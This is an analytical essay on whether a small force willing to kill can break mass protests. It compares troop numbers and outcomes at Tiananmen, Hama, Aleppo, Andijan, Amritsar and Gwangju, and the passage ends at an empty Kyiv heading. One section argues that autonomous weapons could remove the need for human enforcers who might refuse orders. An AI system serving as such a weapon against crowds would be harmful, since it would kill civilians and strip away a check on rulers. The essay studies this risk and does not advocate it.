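# Whether small automated forces could break mass protest by killing

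## What does it mean to break a mass protest?

In a mass protest, large numbers of people gather in public to press a demand on their government. Mass protests have helped bring down some governments, while others have survived them, often by sending soldiers, police or militia members to use force. The crowd in a big protest outnumbers these enforcers, sometimes by hundreds to one, yet governments have cleared some very large crowds in a single night.

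There are two rival explanations of how governments have broken mass protests. The first is that a government needs enough enforcers relative to the number of protesters (the force ratio), because a crowd will overwhelm or outlast a force that is too small. The second is that a government needs only one unit that will actually kill, because almost any unit with rifles can beat an unarmed crowd.

### Numbers or willingness

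The argument that breaking a mass protest takes many enforcers starts with the area they have to hold. An enforcer can watch only one stretch of street at a time, and people who leave one square can gather in the next. Armies in civil wars have the same problem, and *The Logic of Violence*, by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, collects two centuries of complaints about it from commanders and officials. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union during the Second World War, the German army had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties across 43,000 square miles with more than 1,500 villages and collective farms, or about one man per village. A German division reported in 1943 that partisans reoccupied whatever districts its troops left.

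Military planners have tried to estimate how many troops it takes to stabilise a country. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, studied 13 historical cases and concluded that success took 20 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq in 2003, with 25 million people, that meant 500,000 troops. An article from the U.S. Army gives 20 to 25 per 1,000 as the usual recommendation but warns that any fixed ratio depends heavily on the situation. The figure is often repeated, but McGrath, who compared seven military operations from the past hundred years, found some of the assumptions behind it questionable. It also comes from operations across whole countries, often against armed opponents who hid among the population, whereas a crowd in a square is in plain view and mostly unarmed.

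The case for willingness starts from that difference. In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) observed that a state's weapons have always been vastly superior to anything people can muster for themselves, from beer bottles to guns. In a contest of violence alone, the government wins as long as its soldiers obey and use their weapons. Revolutions succeed anyway, so she concluded that obedience must be what fails. One might infer that most of the troops in a crackdown are surplus. A ruler who cannot tell which units will shoot may send many in the hope that some will, but a ruler who could be sure of one unit might send only that one.

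In an ordinary crackdown, the size of the force a government sent is weak evidence of the size it needed. If a ruler sends ten thousand soldiers and the crowd goes home, it may have taken all ten thousand to cover the streets, or three hundred may have done all the shooting that mattered while the others stood by. Better evidence would come from small forces that were plainly willing to kill and faced large crowds, and from large forces that failed even though their soldiers obeyed.

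### Dispersal, suppression and lasting control

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "break" to mean three different things. In an invented case, 100,000 people in a country of ten million fill the capital's main square. Two hundred soldiers open fire in the evening, and by midnight the square is empty. The soldiers have achieved the first of the three, dispersal, which means driving a crowd from a place on a given day.

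Ten days later there are crowds in six other towns, and the two hundred soldiers cannot be in all of them. The government has dispersed one crowd, but it has not achieved suppression, which means ending the movement so that it does not return to the streets for months or years. If the shooting instead frightens everyone so badly that nobody marches again for two years, the government has suppressed the movement. But it still lacks lasting control if dockers work at half speed, shopkeepers hide their takings from the tax office, and officials deliberately lose orders they dislike. Lasting control is the ability to govern the country afterwards, with taxes paid, work done and orders followed.

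Force ratios vary greatly by task. Two hundred soldiers against 100,000 protesters is one for every 500. Quinlivan's rule, applied to the whole country, would call for 200,000 troops, a thousand times as many. Both figures could be right, because the rule concerns something close to lasting control and the two hundred soldiers achieved only dispersal. Much of the disagreement between people who emphasize numbers and people who emphasize willingness may come from treating these tasks as the same. A square can be easy for a small unit to empty even if governing the country takes a very large force.

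The killings in Dili, the capital of East Timor, show how much the short-term and later results of shooting protesters can differ. On November 12, 1991, Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession that had become a protest against Indonesia's occupation. An independent commission estimated that 271 people died. According to *When repression backfires* (Martin, 2026), the killings and subsequent arrests were devastating for the East Timorese in the short term. But Western journalists had seen the shooting, and a film-maker's footage of it reached audiences abroad, where support for East Timor grew sharply. In 1999 nearly 80 per cent of East Timorese voters chose independence, and the country became independent in 2002.

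Martin calls such a result backfire, meaning that repression brings more protest or makes the government lose support that it needs. He is careful about how much the massacre explains. Indonesia's ruler, Suharto, had fallen in 1998 after protests in Indonesia itself, and Martin says only that the reaction to Dili "arguably" played a key role. Repression does not reliably backfire. Martin points out that Indonesian forces had carried out earlier massacres in East Timor with no such effect, and that the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–1966 caused little outrage.

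Research on how repression affects protest is unsettled. In their introductory chapter, *Nonviolent Strategy and Repression Management*, the sociologists Lee Smithey and Lester Kurtz report that studies have found repression to increase protest, to reduce it and to leave it unchanged. They describe one proposal that the relationship follows a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Mild repression can stop a movement that has barely begun, and very severe repression can destroy one that is well under way, with Tiananmen Square as their example, while repression between those extremes tends to increase protest. If that is right, a government that kills a few people may do worse at stopping protest than one that kills nobody or one that kills a great many.

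Arendt was more definite about lasting control. She held that violence can always destroy power, by which she meant people's capacity to act together, but can never create it. She thought that if Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of Britain, the outcome would have been "massacre and submission". But she argued that rulers who kill unarmed crowds are left with a country less able to act together. In her reading, Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because they saw that more of it would paralyze the whole country, not because they feared an uprising, which terror is very good at preventing.

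### Two senses of "selective"

People who think a little killing would be enough often say it could be "selective". The word can mean that few people die, or that the killers choose particular people for what they believe those people have done, and the two meanings are easily confused.

Kalyvas calls violence selective when those who use it try to establish individual guilt. Indiscriminate violence relies instead on guilt by association. As he puts it in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, it picks its victims for belonging to some group, whatever they did as individuals. That group may be a family, a village, a nation or the people who happened to be in a certain street. The distinction does not depend on how many people are killed. By one estimate that Kalyvas cites, the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, killed selectively on a large scale, assassinating as many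 as 50,000 individually chosen people in a decade and a half. German patrols in occupied Athens killed indiscriminately when they answered the death of a soldier, as they sometimes did, by arresting the first fifty people who walked down the street and shooting them. It is therefore clearer to use "selective" only for how victims are chosen, and to speak of a low death toll when that is what one means.

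The crackdowns at Hama in 1982, Tiananmen in 1989 and Andijan in 2005, which people usually cite to show that ruthlessness suffices, are poor evidence for what a handful of carefully chosen killings would achieve. Even where the dead were few compared with the size of the crowd, the soldiers had not chosen them for anything they had done as individuals.

The choice of victims matters because other people infer from it how to stay safe. If a government kills organisers, a person can stay safe by not organising. If it kills whoever is in the street, staying at home may help, as long as the killing is confined to the street. If it kills at random, obedience protects nobody, and in a civil war frightened people may decide they are safer with the other side. Kalyvas therefore proposes that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war, though he calls this a conjecture and notes some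 cases in which it worked better than people generally think. He also grants that random violence may serve a dictator who has no armed rival, since his subjects have no other side to join. This exception makes it harder to apply his claim to mass protest, where there is often no rival army to join.

Selective violence requires information. A government cannot single out organisers unless it knows who they are, and it learns that mostly from people who cooperate with it, who need to believe that it can protect them. Selective violence therefore requires informers and a lasting presence as well as a willing shooter. Indiscriminate violence takes far fewer resources, and Kalyvas thinks that this is the main reason why armed groups use it even where it harms their cause. The effect of violence also depends on whether people believe that the victims were chosen. The killers do not control that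 belief, though Kalyvas notes that a force can shoot isolated individuals at random and pretend that it had reasons.

### Why rulers depend on enforcers

The idea that a ruler's power depends on other people's obedience is old. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, given that "Force is always on the side of the governed". He explained this by opinion, meaning that people obey because they think the government is useful to them, has a right to rule, or upholds their right to their property. He held that even despots depended on opinion, since a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

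Hume wrote that a favourable opinion makes a government secure when it prevails among the people at large or "among those who have the force in their hands". The second group may be quite small, so his argument is less reassuring for the governed than it may seem. He ruled out a tyrant with no willing followers, since "as a single man, his bodily force can reach but a small way". Fear of a ruler therefore depends on somebody already obeying him for another reason.

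Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent struggle, turned this observation into a theory of how subjects can bring a government down. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions, meaning the ability to punish. Each depends on people who can withhold their help. Workers can stop work, officials can ignore instructions, and soldiers and police can carry out repression laxly or mutiny. Enforcers defect when they refuse orders, stand aside or change sides, and this can happen very quickly. Arendt noted that in the Hungarian revolution of 1956 the government's weapons passed to the rebels within hours.

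Scholars in Sharp's tradition call this cooperation "consent", which can mislead. Smithey and Kurtz prefer "obedience" or "compliance", because a person who pays taxes to a government he hates is still helping it function. They add that withdrawing cooperation weakens an institution unless it can easily replace the people who disobey.

Sharp recognised that loyal police and soldiers can punish everyone else, but he argued that something other than punishment must hold the enforcers themselves together. He added that a government needs skill and effort from its subjects, which are hard to extract by threats. Punishment also works only on people who fear it enough to cooperate again, and if they keep refusing, he wrote, "the end of the regime is in sight". This last argument depends on people continuing to refuse, and Sharp conceded that a united minority can deal with a disorganised majority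 one person at a time. His theory is also hard to test in this form, because its defenders can always say that a crushed movement did not hold out for long enough. Its distinction between two kinds of dependence is still useful. Rulers need enforcers to do the shooting, and they need the rest of the population to keep the country running. Either group can refuse while the other obeys.

### Remote-controlled and autonomous weapons

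Arendt allowed one exception to her claim that no government can rest on violence alone. Robot soldiers, she wrote, would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. She was repeating forecasts that such soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". The forecasts were badly wrong about the timing, but the argument does not depend on it. She thought better weapons had barely changed the odds between governments and rebels, because those odds were already so uneven. Robots would matter because the ruler would no longer have to persuade anyone to fire.

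Remote-controlled and autonomous weapons differ in whether a person chooses each target. With a remote-controlled weapon, such as an armed drone flown from a distant base, a human operator does. The operator is still an enforcer who can refuse, although he is in no danger from the crowd and a government may need far fewer operators than riflemen. Someone must still decide to send an autonomous weapon, but once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human choice.

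*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. Automation could take over much of their work. If rulers have mainly lacked people willing to shoot, a small force of machines might make up for that, but if they have lacked numbers, machines will help only to the extent that a government can field enough of them.

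## How many troops did it take at Tiananmen, Hama and Andijan?

At Hama in 1982, Beijing in 1989 and Andijan, Uzbekistan, in 2005, soldiers killed hundreds or thousands of people, and the government survived. To judge whether a small force was enough, we need to know how many troops each government mobilised and how many of them fired. There are rough figures for how many were mobilised in Beijing and Hama, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many fired in any of the three cases.

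The number of troops sent can be much larger than the number who do the killing. On June 27, 1980, the day after an attempt on the life of Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, helicopters brought 550 soldiers to an airfield near the prison at Palmyra. According to a report to the Syrian government by Amnesty International (1983), based on allegations that it could not fully investigate, 80 of the soldiers went to the prison in groups of ten and killed between 600 and 1,000 prisoners in their cells. Another 20 guarded the helicopters, and the other 450 waited. That is one soldier for every one or two prisoners killed if everyone who flew in is counted, and one for every seven to thirteen if only the men who went to the prison are.

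The prisoners could not run or fight back, so Palmyra is weak evidence of what eighty men could do to a crowd. The 450 who waited may not have been needed, or they may have been kept in reserve in case of a revolt or a rescue.

### Beijing, 1989

The protests in Beijing began in April 1989, after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reformist former leader of the Communist Party. At their height in mid-May they drew around a million people. The government declared martial law in parts of the city on May 20 and sent in the army, but unarmed residents surrounded the first columns of trucks and stopped them. The soldiers had orders that day not to use lethal force, even if their own lives were in danger, and after a few days they pulled back to the outskirts. On the night of June 3 the army returned and opened fire, and by the next morning it held Tiananmen Square.

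Major General Xu Qinxian, one of the generals who was supposed to lead the first attempt, had refused. He commanded the 38th Group Army, which The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* describes as one of China's most prestigious formations. The public knew little about his court-martial until November 25, 2025, when a six-hour video of it appeared online, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Human Rights in China published an English version of the proceedings ten days later in *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

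On the afternoon of May 18, Xu came from the hospital to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. His superiors told him to send 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by May 20, with weapons and ammunition. He asked some practical questions, including whether there were enough armoured vehicles, and then objected. He said that this was a mass political movement and called mainly for political means. If force was necessary, he said, the police should be enough, and if the army had to come, it should wait in the suburbs as a deterrent.

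Xu also thought that soldiers could not do the job properly. He told the court that the lines are clear in battle, but here good and bad people, and the army and the common people, were all mixed together. This is the problem of selective violence from a field commander's point of view. His superiors had told him that the weapons would include heavy machine guns, and a unit firing those into a crowded street cannot pick out the people it thinks guilty. Xu admitted at the trial that he had warned that whoever carried out such an order might become a "sinner of history".

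Xu refused only to command the 38th himself, so his case doesn't prove that a ruler can lose an army when its commander refuses. After his superiors rebuked him, he telephoned the order to his political commissar, the Party's representative in the 38th, and said that he himself would not command. At his trial he said that the unit should carry out the order and that only he was unwilling to take part. The prosecutor claimed that Xu had seriously disrupted the deployment, but the evidence of harm he read out consisted of foreign news reports and leaflets from the square. The 38th went in under someone else, entering the city from the west along the route where soldiers did most of the killing. Xu went to prison, but no one has shown that his refusal deprived the government of any of the 15,000 men.

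The two attempts to enter Beijing are the closest thing to an experiment in these cases. The same army faced the same residents in the same streets two weeks apart, and it got through only when it was shooting. This seems to be strong evidence that willingness to shoot matters more than numbers, though it may not be conclusive because the number of troops may also have changed. Xu's notes from the May 18 meeting mention "deploying 50,000 troops", while the usual figure for the whole operation is 200,000. But the extra troops were probably not the main reason the army got through. Residents had stopped the first columns by standing in front of trucks, which would also stop a longer column if its drivers were unwilling to run anyone over.

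The usual figure of 200,000 troops for Tiananmen comes from one man, Wu Renhua, who trained as a historian of ancient China, took part in the protests and was among the last few thousand people to leave the square. Wu (2017), in *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’*, lists units from fourteen group armies, along with airborne troops, artillery, tanks, garrison troops and armed police, and puts the total at over 200,000. He explained his method in an interview with Yaxue Cao (2016), *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre*. After the crackdown, the government gave awards to units that it identified only by five-digit codes. Wu spent years matching the codes to real units, largely by reading veterans' casual conversations on internet forums, and then added up the sizes of the units that had entered Beijing.

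Wu's figure is one scholar's reconstruction from open sources, but it is plausible. No group army came in full. The 38th had about 70,000 men, by Wu's account, and its May 18 orders called for 15,000. If all fourteen group armies had sent that many, the total would have been 210,000. They surely sent different numbers, so this only checks that Wu's figure is about the right size.

Two hundred thousand troops came to Beijing, but nobody has counted how many of them fired. Wu places the worst of the killing on West Chang'an Avenue, the main road into the square from the west. The 38th had orders to send 15,000 men. Even if all of them had fired, which is very unlikely, they would have made up less than 8 per cent of the whole force. Other units killed people too. On the morning of June 4, Wu saw tanks charge a file of students at an intersection called Liubukou, killing eleven. Still, the soldiers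 who killed could easily have been one in twenty of the troops in the city, or fewer.

Some of the others were probably there to watch the army itself. Wu's book has a section on the leadership's precautions against coups and mutinies. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that from June 5 to June 7, convoys shuttled between positions in and around Beijing as if preparing to fight one another. They did not fight, and the army held together.

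The death toll is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A report to the Politburo on June 19 gave 218 civilians and 23 soldiers and armed police. Human Rights in China has published the names of 155 victims, which is a minimum. The New York Times says hundreds were killed and, by some estimates, thousands. Wu, who has studied the night longer than almost anyone, told Cao that he had no answer and would not "just casually answer 2,000 or 3,000".

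The army took about a day to clear the square and the roads leading to it, from noon on June 3 to a little after ten the next morning in Wu's account. This dispersed the protesters there, but the rest of the movement grew for some days. The Los Angeles Times reported that news of the massacre brought hundreds of thousands of people into the streets of Shanghai, where they blocked roads with commandeered buses and nearly stopped the factories. Workers and residents in Beijing also kept protesting, and many suffered severely for it. The authorities then carried out what Wu calls a large-scale campaign of investigations and arrests.

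Shanghai offers the best evidence from 1989 that a small force can break a mass protest. The army had concentrated its killing in Beijing, yet Shanghai's protests ended within days without a massacre there, and the movement collapsed across a country of more than a billion people. Perhaps people elsewhere had understood what the government was prepared to do. But the police were also making arrests across the country in the same weeks, which required officers, informers and files in every large city. We can't know whether the movement would have collapsed without those arrests.

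### Hama, 1982, and Aleppo, 1980

The killing at Hama took place during a battle for the city. According to Amnesty International's 1983 report, ninety soldiers surrounded a house in the old quarter after dark on February 2, 1982, expecting to find weapons belonging to the Muslim Brotherhood, an outlawed Islamist movement. Insurgents ambushed the soldiers, took their uniforms and took positions on the rooftops. In the morning the insurgents announced from the minarets that they had "liberated" the city. They occupied government buildings, emptied the local armoury and began executing officials and people they considered collaborators. They killed at least fifty people that day.

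The government sealed off the city and bombarded its old districts from the air and with artillery so that tanks and troops could get through the narrow streets. On February 15 the defence minister declared the uprising over. The troops then spent two more weeks searching houses and making mass arrests, and some of the worst reported killings of civilians date from this period. Amnesty International heard, for example, that soldiers had executed seventy people outside the municipal hospital on February 19. The operation lasted 27 days.

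Estimates of the force at Hama vary threefold. Amnesty International, drawing on news reports and its own informants, estimated 6,000 to 8,000 soldiers, and repeated that figure thirty years later (Amnesty International 2012). Many accounts give about 12,000. Residents and eyewitnesses cited by New Lines Magazine put it at 20,000. The estimates may differ partly because some count only the soldiers sent in the first days, while others count all those who passed through the city in a month. How many soldiers fired is unknown, but the share was presumably much higher than in Beijing because this was a battle fought with tanks and artillery.

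Estimates of the dead vary even more. Amnesty International reported 10,000 to 25,000 dead on all sides. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group founded in 2011, puts the toll at 30,000 to 40,000, according to The National (2025). A dataset of battle deaths cited by the Polynational War Memorial, an online compilation, gives a range of 2,075 to almost 28,000 for the conflict. The same compilation repeats a report by the journalist Thomas Friedman that Rifaat al-Assad, the president's brother and a commander of the assault, later boasted of killing 38,000. His boast is weak evidence, since he wanted people to be afraid. The Assad governments never investigated the deaths.

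Hama is a poor example of what a small force can do. The army was fighting people with rifles and rocket launchers, so the battle doesn't show how many troops it would take to clear an unarmed crowd. The force was also large relative to the population, larger than the one in Beijing. Hama had roughly 200,000 inhabitants in 1982, so even 6,000 soldiers would have been 30 per 1,000 inhabitants, and 20,000 would have been 100. Beijing, a municipality of nearly eleven million people, had 200,000 troops, or a little under 20 per 1,000.

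Two years earlier the government had sent a much larger force, some 30,000 men, to Aleppo, where the opposition looked more like a mass movement. Armed Islamists were killing officials there, but people were also demonstrating, and in March 1980 a strike shut the business district for two weeks and set off sympathy strikes in other cities. Troops surrounded Aleppo and moved in at the start of April. They sealed off neighbourhoods one after another and searched them house by house. They had largely regained control by May, but the killing went on through the summer. In August commandos took residents of one district to a cemetery and shot more than eighty. In all, security forces killed perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people and arrested at least 8,000.

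Relative to population, the government used roughly similar numbers of troops in Aleppo and Hama. Aleppo had 30,000 troops for about a million inhabitants, or about 30 per 1,000, the same as the lowest estimate for Hama. The force in Hama was perhaps a quarter the size, and at least five times as many people died there as in Aleppo, where at most 2,000 died. The smaller force mostly reflects the size of the city, so it is weak evidence that a government can replace soldiers with ruthlessness. The difference in method had a lot to do with the insurgents' having taken Hama outright.

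A smaller massacre in Hama the year before the siege is better evidence of what limited killing does. In April 1981, after an ambush at a checkpoint near the city, special forces and an armoured brigade sealed off parts of Hama, dragged people from their homes and shot them in the street. Amnesty International had the names of 123 of the dead, and some reports gave a total of 350. Ten months later, insurgents controlled the city. The massacre may have driven people to join them or merely failed to stop them, but it did not suppress the uprising.

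After the killing of 1982, the Assad family ruled Syria until December 2024, and for most of that time people in Hama did not even talk about what had happened. A survivor, Iman Al Alwani, described the fear of informers to The National after the government fell: "We used to feel that the walls could hear us." The government also went on arresting the city's people and kept them out of leading positions, according to New Lines Magazine. The shelling may have started the silence, but the security services maintained it for decades.

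### Andijan, 2005

Of the three, Andijan comes closest to a small force clearing a large crowd. In spring 2005 the Uzbek authorities were trying 23 popular local businessmen for religious extremism. According to Human Rights Watch's *Bullets Were Falling Like Rain* (2005), between 50 and 100 men, many of them friends and relatives of the defendants, attacked a police building and a barracks on the night of May 12. They seized automatic rifles and grenades, broke open the prison and occupied the regional government building on the main square. They held between 20 and 40 hostages there during the next day.

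They also called people to the square. Witnesses told the UN human rights office that 2,000 to 3,000 had arrived by nine in the morning (OHCHR, *Report of the Mission to Kyrgyzstan*, 2006). Human Rights Watch estimates that up to 10,000 were there by noon. Nearly all of them were unarmed, and many had brought their children. They took turns at a microphone to complain about poverty, unemployment and unfair trials. The gunmen mostly stayed around the building and at the edges of the square.

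Government forces shot at the crowd in Andijan all day without dispersing it. They first fired from a military vehicle between six and seven in the morning. From about nine, an armoured personnel carrier drove past every hour or two, followed by soldiers in a truck who fired at people on the edges of the crowd. Human Rights Watch thinks these attacks killed well over a dozen people and possibly as many as fifty. Some witnesses interviewed by OHCHR gave higher numbers. People threw themselves to the ground, then got up and continued the meeting once the vehicles had gone.

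A furniture maker who had seen a boy shot in front of him in Andijan told Human Rights Watch, "When we were shot at, we came back." People believed that the president, Islam Karimov, was on his way to hear them. They also thought they were safer together, because the government would deal with them one by one if they went home. The soldiers were clearly prepared to kill and the crowd was almost entirely unarmed, yet after some ten hours it was larger than when the shooting began. This counts against the view that a few willing shooters are always enough. But the government may not yet have been trying to clear the square. It negotiated with the gunmen for part of the day, and no official ever told the crowd to leave.

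By about four o'clock, troops, armoured vehicles and parked buses had closed most of the streets around the square. Soon after five, soldiers fired into the crowd from several sides. People ran north up Cholpon Prospect in two groups, with hostages in front as human shields. Near a school, soldiers behind sandbags were waiting for them, along with armoured vehicles and snipers in the surrounding buildings. Almost everyone in the first group of about 300 people died. More than 600 survivors from the second group walked through the night to the border with Kyrgyzstan. Two people who had lain wounded among the bodies said that soldiers were still killing the injured the next morning.

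No published source gives the total number of soldiers involved, and Human Rights Watch could not establish which units were responsible. Its witnesses gave only partial accounts. One journalist saw an open truck carrying 30 or 40 soldiers stop and the soldiers begin to fire. Another, who had run into a park to escape the shooting, counted five trucks behind the armoured vehicles. If all five were equally full, they carried 150 to 200 men, or one for every 50 to 70 people in a crowd of 10,000. This is a guess based on two brief sightings, and it leaves out the vehicle crews, the snipers, the soldiers at the school and everyone at the roadblocks. Hundreds of people may well have fired that evening, but nobody can rule out a thousand or more.

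Many witnesses told OHCHR that the soldiers did not seem to be from the region. Some described them as taller, with a different complexion. The witnesses apparently assumed that local soldiers would not have shot their own people. They may have been wrong about where the soldiers came from, but if they were right, the government had got troops who were willing to shoot by choosing a unit from outside the region.

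The Uzbek government and its critics disagreed about how many people died at Andijan and whether they were armed. The first official toll, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2005), was 169, including 32 law enforcement officers, and the prosecutor general said that everyone the security forces had killed was armed. The official toll later rose to 173 and then to 187. The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) interviewed refugees and estimated 300 to 500 deaths, a figure it repeated on the tenth anniversary (ODIHR, 2015). Human Rights Watch put the deaths in the hundreds and said that the overwhelming majority of the crowd was unarmed. Other estimates went as high as the 1,000 given by the Helsinki Federation in Dawn's *1,000 killed in Uzbekistan unrest, says HR body*.

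The official figure is hard to believe. OHCHR received information that some 400 bodies lay around the school on the morning of May 14, and a woman looking for her son told Human Rights Watch she had seen 390 names on the lists at a morgue. Both organisations relied heavily on refugees who had fled along the same avenue, where the shooting was worst, and they knew very little about people who had left in other directions. Their figures could therefore be too low or too high.

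The square was empty by nightfall, and the government then brought in many more people to keep the city quiet. Ten days later, a Human Rights Watch researcher passed six checkpoints in an hour on one road into Andijan. Police went from house to house to see who was missing, and warned residents not to talk to journalists. Within days of the massacre, people who had been eager to give interviews were running away from anyone who asked for one. Young men in blue camouflage, mostly hired students, watched the streets, and neighbourhood committees reported strangers. In September, human rights groups described mass detentions, torture and forced confessions, according to IPS's *Andijan Killings Set Off Massive Crackdown* (2005). Karimov stayed in power until he died in 2016.

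### Shooting, sealing and searching

The three cases are much better evidence about dispersal than about suppression. Andijan suggests that a few hundred soldiers can empty a square of thousands in an evening if they fire into the crowd without stopping. It also suggests that limited killing may not be enough, since the crowd stayed after the morning's attacks. It is unclear how much the roadblocks helped empty the square. They trapped people who were already running, so their main effect may have been to increase the number of dead.

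The army's failure in Beijing in May and its success in June are good evidence that soldiers who will not shoot cannot get through a city whose residents are determined to stop them, however many trucks the soldiers have. They do not establish that a small number of soldiers who will shoot could do it alone. Those who fired were supported by perhaps twenty times as many others, who held streets, guarded the approaches and stood ready in case a unit changed sides. Without that support, residents might have closed in behind the shooters, or they might still have fled.

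After the shooting, all three governments needed people to staff checkpoints, search houses, recognise faces, question prisoners and keep lists. This work has little to do with a readiness to kill, and most of those who did it probably never fired at anyone. It takes time and local knowledge, and it has to go on in many places at once. A ruler who could rely on a few hundred shooters would still have had to find people for this work, and would have needed a different kind of obedience from them.

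The ratios below use round figures for population. Where a source gives a range, the table keeps it.

| Case | Troops mobilised | People they faced | Force ratio | Troops who fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 1989 | About 200,000 (Wu) | Crowd on June 3–4 unknown; about a million at the peak in May; nearly 11 million inhabitants | A little under 20 per 1,000 inhabitants; 1 for every 5 protesters if a million had been out | Unknown; probably a small share |
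| Hama, 1982 | 6,000–8,000 (Amnesty International) to 20,000 (residents, in New Lines Magazine) | Armed insurgents, number uncertain, in a city of roughly 200,000 | 30 to 100 per 1,000 inhabitants | Unknown; probably a large share |
| Aleppo, 1980 | About 30,000 | Strikers, demonstrators and armed insurgents in a city of about a million | About 30 per 1,000 inhabitants | Unknown |
| Andijan, 2005 | Unknown | 2,000–3,000 by 9 a.m. (OHCHR); up to 10,000 by noon (Human Rights Watch); 50–100 gunmen | Unknown; 1 for every 50 to 70 protesters if the trucks carried 150–200 men | Unknown; perhaps hundreds |

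## When have a few shooters been enough to clear a crowd?

In 1919, fifty riflemen cleared a crowd of thousands in ten minutes at Amritsar, in British India. In Kyiv in 2014, a police squad of about thirty men shot dozens of protesters in one morning, and the president fled the city the next night. These are the two best cases for judging what a few shooters can do, because we know roughly how large each unit was. Larger forces of soldiers shot at people in Gwangju, South Korea, in 1980 and along the Gaza fence in 2018 and 2019, but in both places people came back, unlike the crowd at Amritsar.

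### Amritsar, 1919

In the spring of 1919, people across Punjab were protesting against the Rowlatt Acts, which made permanent Britain's wartime powers to suspend ordinary trials, public meetings and press freedom. On April 10 police in Amritsar fired on crowds, and rioters killed people and burned buildings. Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer arrived the following night. On the morning of April 13 he banned gatherings but announced the ban in only part of the city. That afternoon he learned that a meeting was going ahead in an enclosed ground called the Jallianwala Bagh.

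The India Office (1920), the London department responsible for India, described what followed in a despatch to the governor general. Dyer took 50 Indian infantrymen with rifles and 40 more who carried only short swords. He also brought two armoured cars, but the lane into the Bagh was too narrow for them. He ordered the riflemen to fire immediately, without warning. They fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes and stopped when they had almost run out of ammunition. The official death toll is 379, with perhaps three times as many wounded. A parallel inquiry by the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, put the death toll closer to 1,500, according to 1914-1918-online's *Amritsar, Massacre of* (2016).

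Dyer thought the crowd in the Bagh numbered about 5,000, while 1914-1918-online gives a figure of up to 20,000. That is one rifleman for every 100 to 400 people, and the crowd fled. But most had little reason to stay. Some were pilgrims, and many were visiting from nearby villages and had probably not heard of the ban. The India Office noted that they had committed no violence and had not tried to resist. Unlike the protesters who stayed in the square at Andijan, few of them can have decided to risk being shot.

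The walls probably slowed the crowd's escape. A witness told the Congress inquiry that there were only four or five small exits, and that bullets hit people as they crowded towards them. A crowd in an open field might well have dispersed sooner, with fewer deaths. The India Office concluded that Dyer had used far more force than he needed to disperse the crowd, though it accepted that some firing might have been unavoidable.

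Dyer said his aim was to produce "a sufficient moral effect" throughout Punjab, and no longer to disperse the crowd. He claimed to have fired only as much as this effect required. He was therefore trying to suppress a movement across a whole province with fifty riflemen, which makes Amritsar an unusually direct test of whether a small force can do that.

Nobody can say how much the ten minutes of shooting in the Bagh did to quiet Punjab. There was rioting the next day in Gujranwala, another town in Punjab, though the rioters may not yet have known what had happened at Amritsar. British aircraft bombed the town. Punjab then became quiet, but the authorities had also imposed martial law. Special tribunals tried rioters and people whose only offence was a speech or a newspaper article, and officers had men flogged in the streets. Six days after the massacre, Dyer issued his "crawling order",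 which made Indians crawl along a street where a mob had attacked a British woman. The India Office remarked that open disorder had ended some time before martial law did, and that martial law might be the reason.

Across India, the massacre backfired. In 1920 Gandhi launched the Non-Cooperation movement, which 1914-1918-online calls the first all-India push for independence. The massacre was only one of its causes. The movement also supported the Ottoman caliph, and the Congress objected to Britain's failure to prosecute Dyer as well as to the shooting. The government in London approved his removal from command and repudiated his doctrine, but he retired on half pay, and a British newspaper's fund raised £26,000 for him.

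Britain's repudiation of Dyer may have weakened whatever fear he had created. A massacre frightens people who were not there mainly if they expect another one, and the British government had announced that its officers must use the minimum of force. Britain kept control of India for another 28 years using an army, a police force and a civil service. The movement against British rule was much larger after 1919 than before.

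### Gwangju, 1980

South Korea's military strongman, General Chun Doo-hwan, had martial law extended to the whole country on May 17, 1980, closing the universities and banning political activity. When students protested the next day in Gwangju, a city in the southwest, paratroopers attacked them and passers-by with clubs and bayonets.

The beatings brought more people out. On May 21 soldiers fired into a large crowd in front of the provincial government building. Residents took weapons from police stations and armouries and fought back, and that evening the troops withdrew to the edge of the city. Units from several airborne brigades had been willing to beat, stab and shoot people, but they still lost the city in four days.

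The army then sealed the roads and waited until it had gathered a much larger force, including troops from a regular infantry division. This force retook the city with tanks before dawn on May 27. By one count, up to 165 people died, but the toll is still disputed.

The paratroopers may have failed because they were too few to hold a city in which so many people had turned against them. Or they may have provoked people by clubbing them before they had killed enough to frighten the rest, which would fit the idea that moderate repression increases protest. We cannot tell from the recapture which explanation is right, because the second force was both larger and readier to shoot from the start, and it was fighting a few armed residents instead of a crowd.

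Chun became president in September 1980 and faced no unrest on that scale for almost seven years, so the army did suppress protest in the end. But the killings became a lasting grievance for the democracy movement. The German journalist Jürgen Hinzpeter had filmed in the city, and his footage reached audiences abroad. In June 1987 mass protests spread through the country again, and this time the government conceded direct presidential elections instead of sending in the army. It had other reasons for restraint, including the Olympics due in Seoul the following year, but Gwangju was a recent reminder of how badly a crackdown could go.

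### Kyiv, 2014

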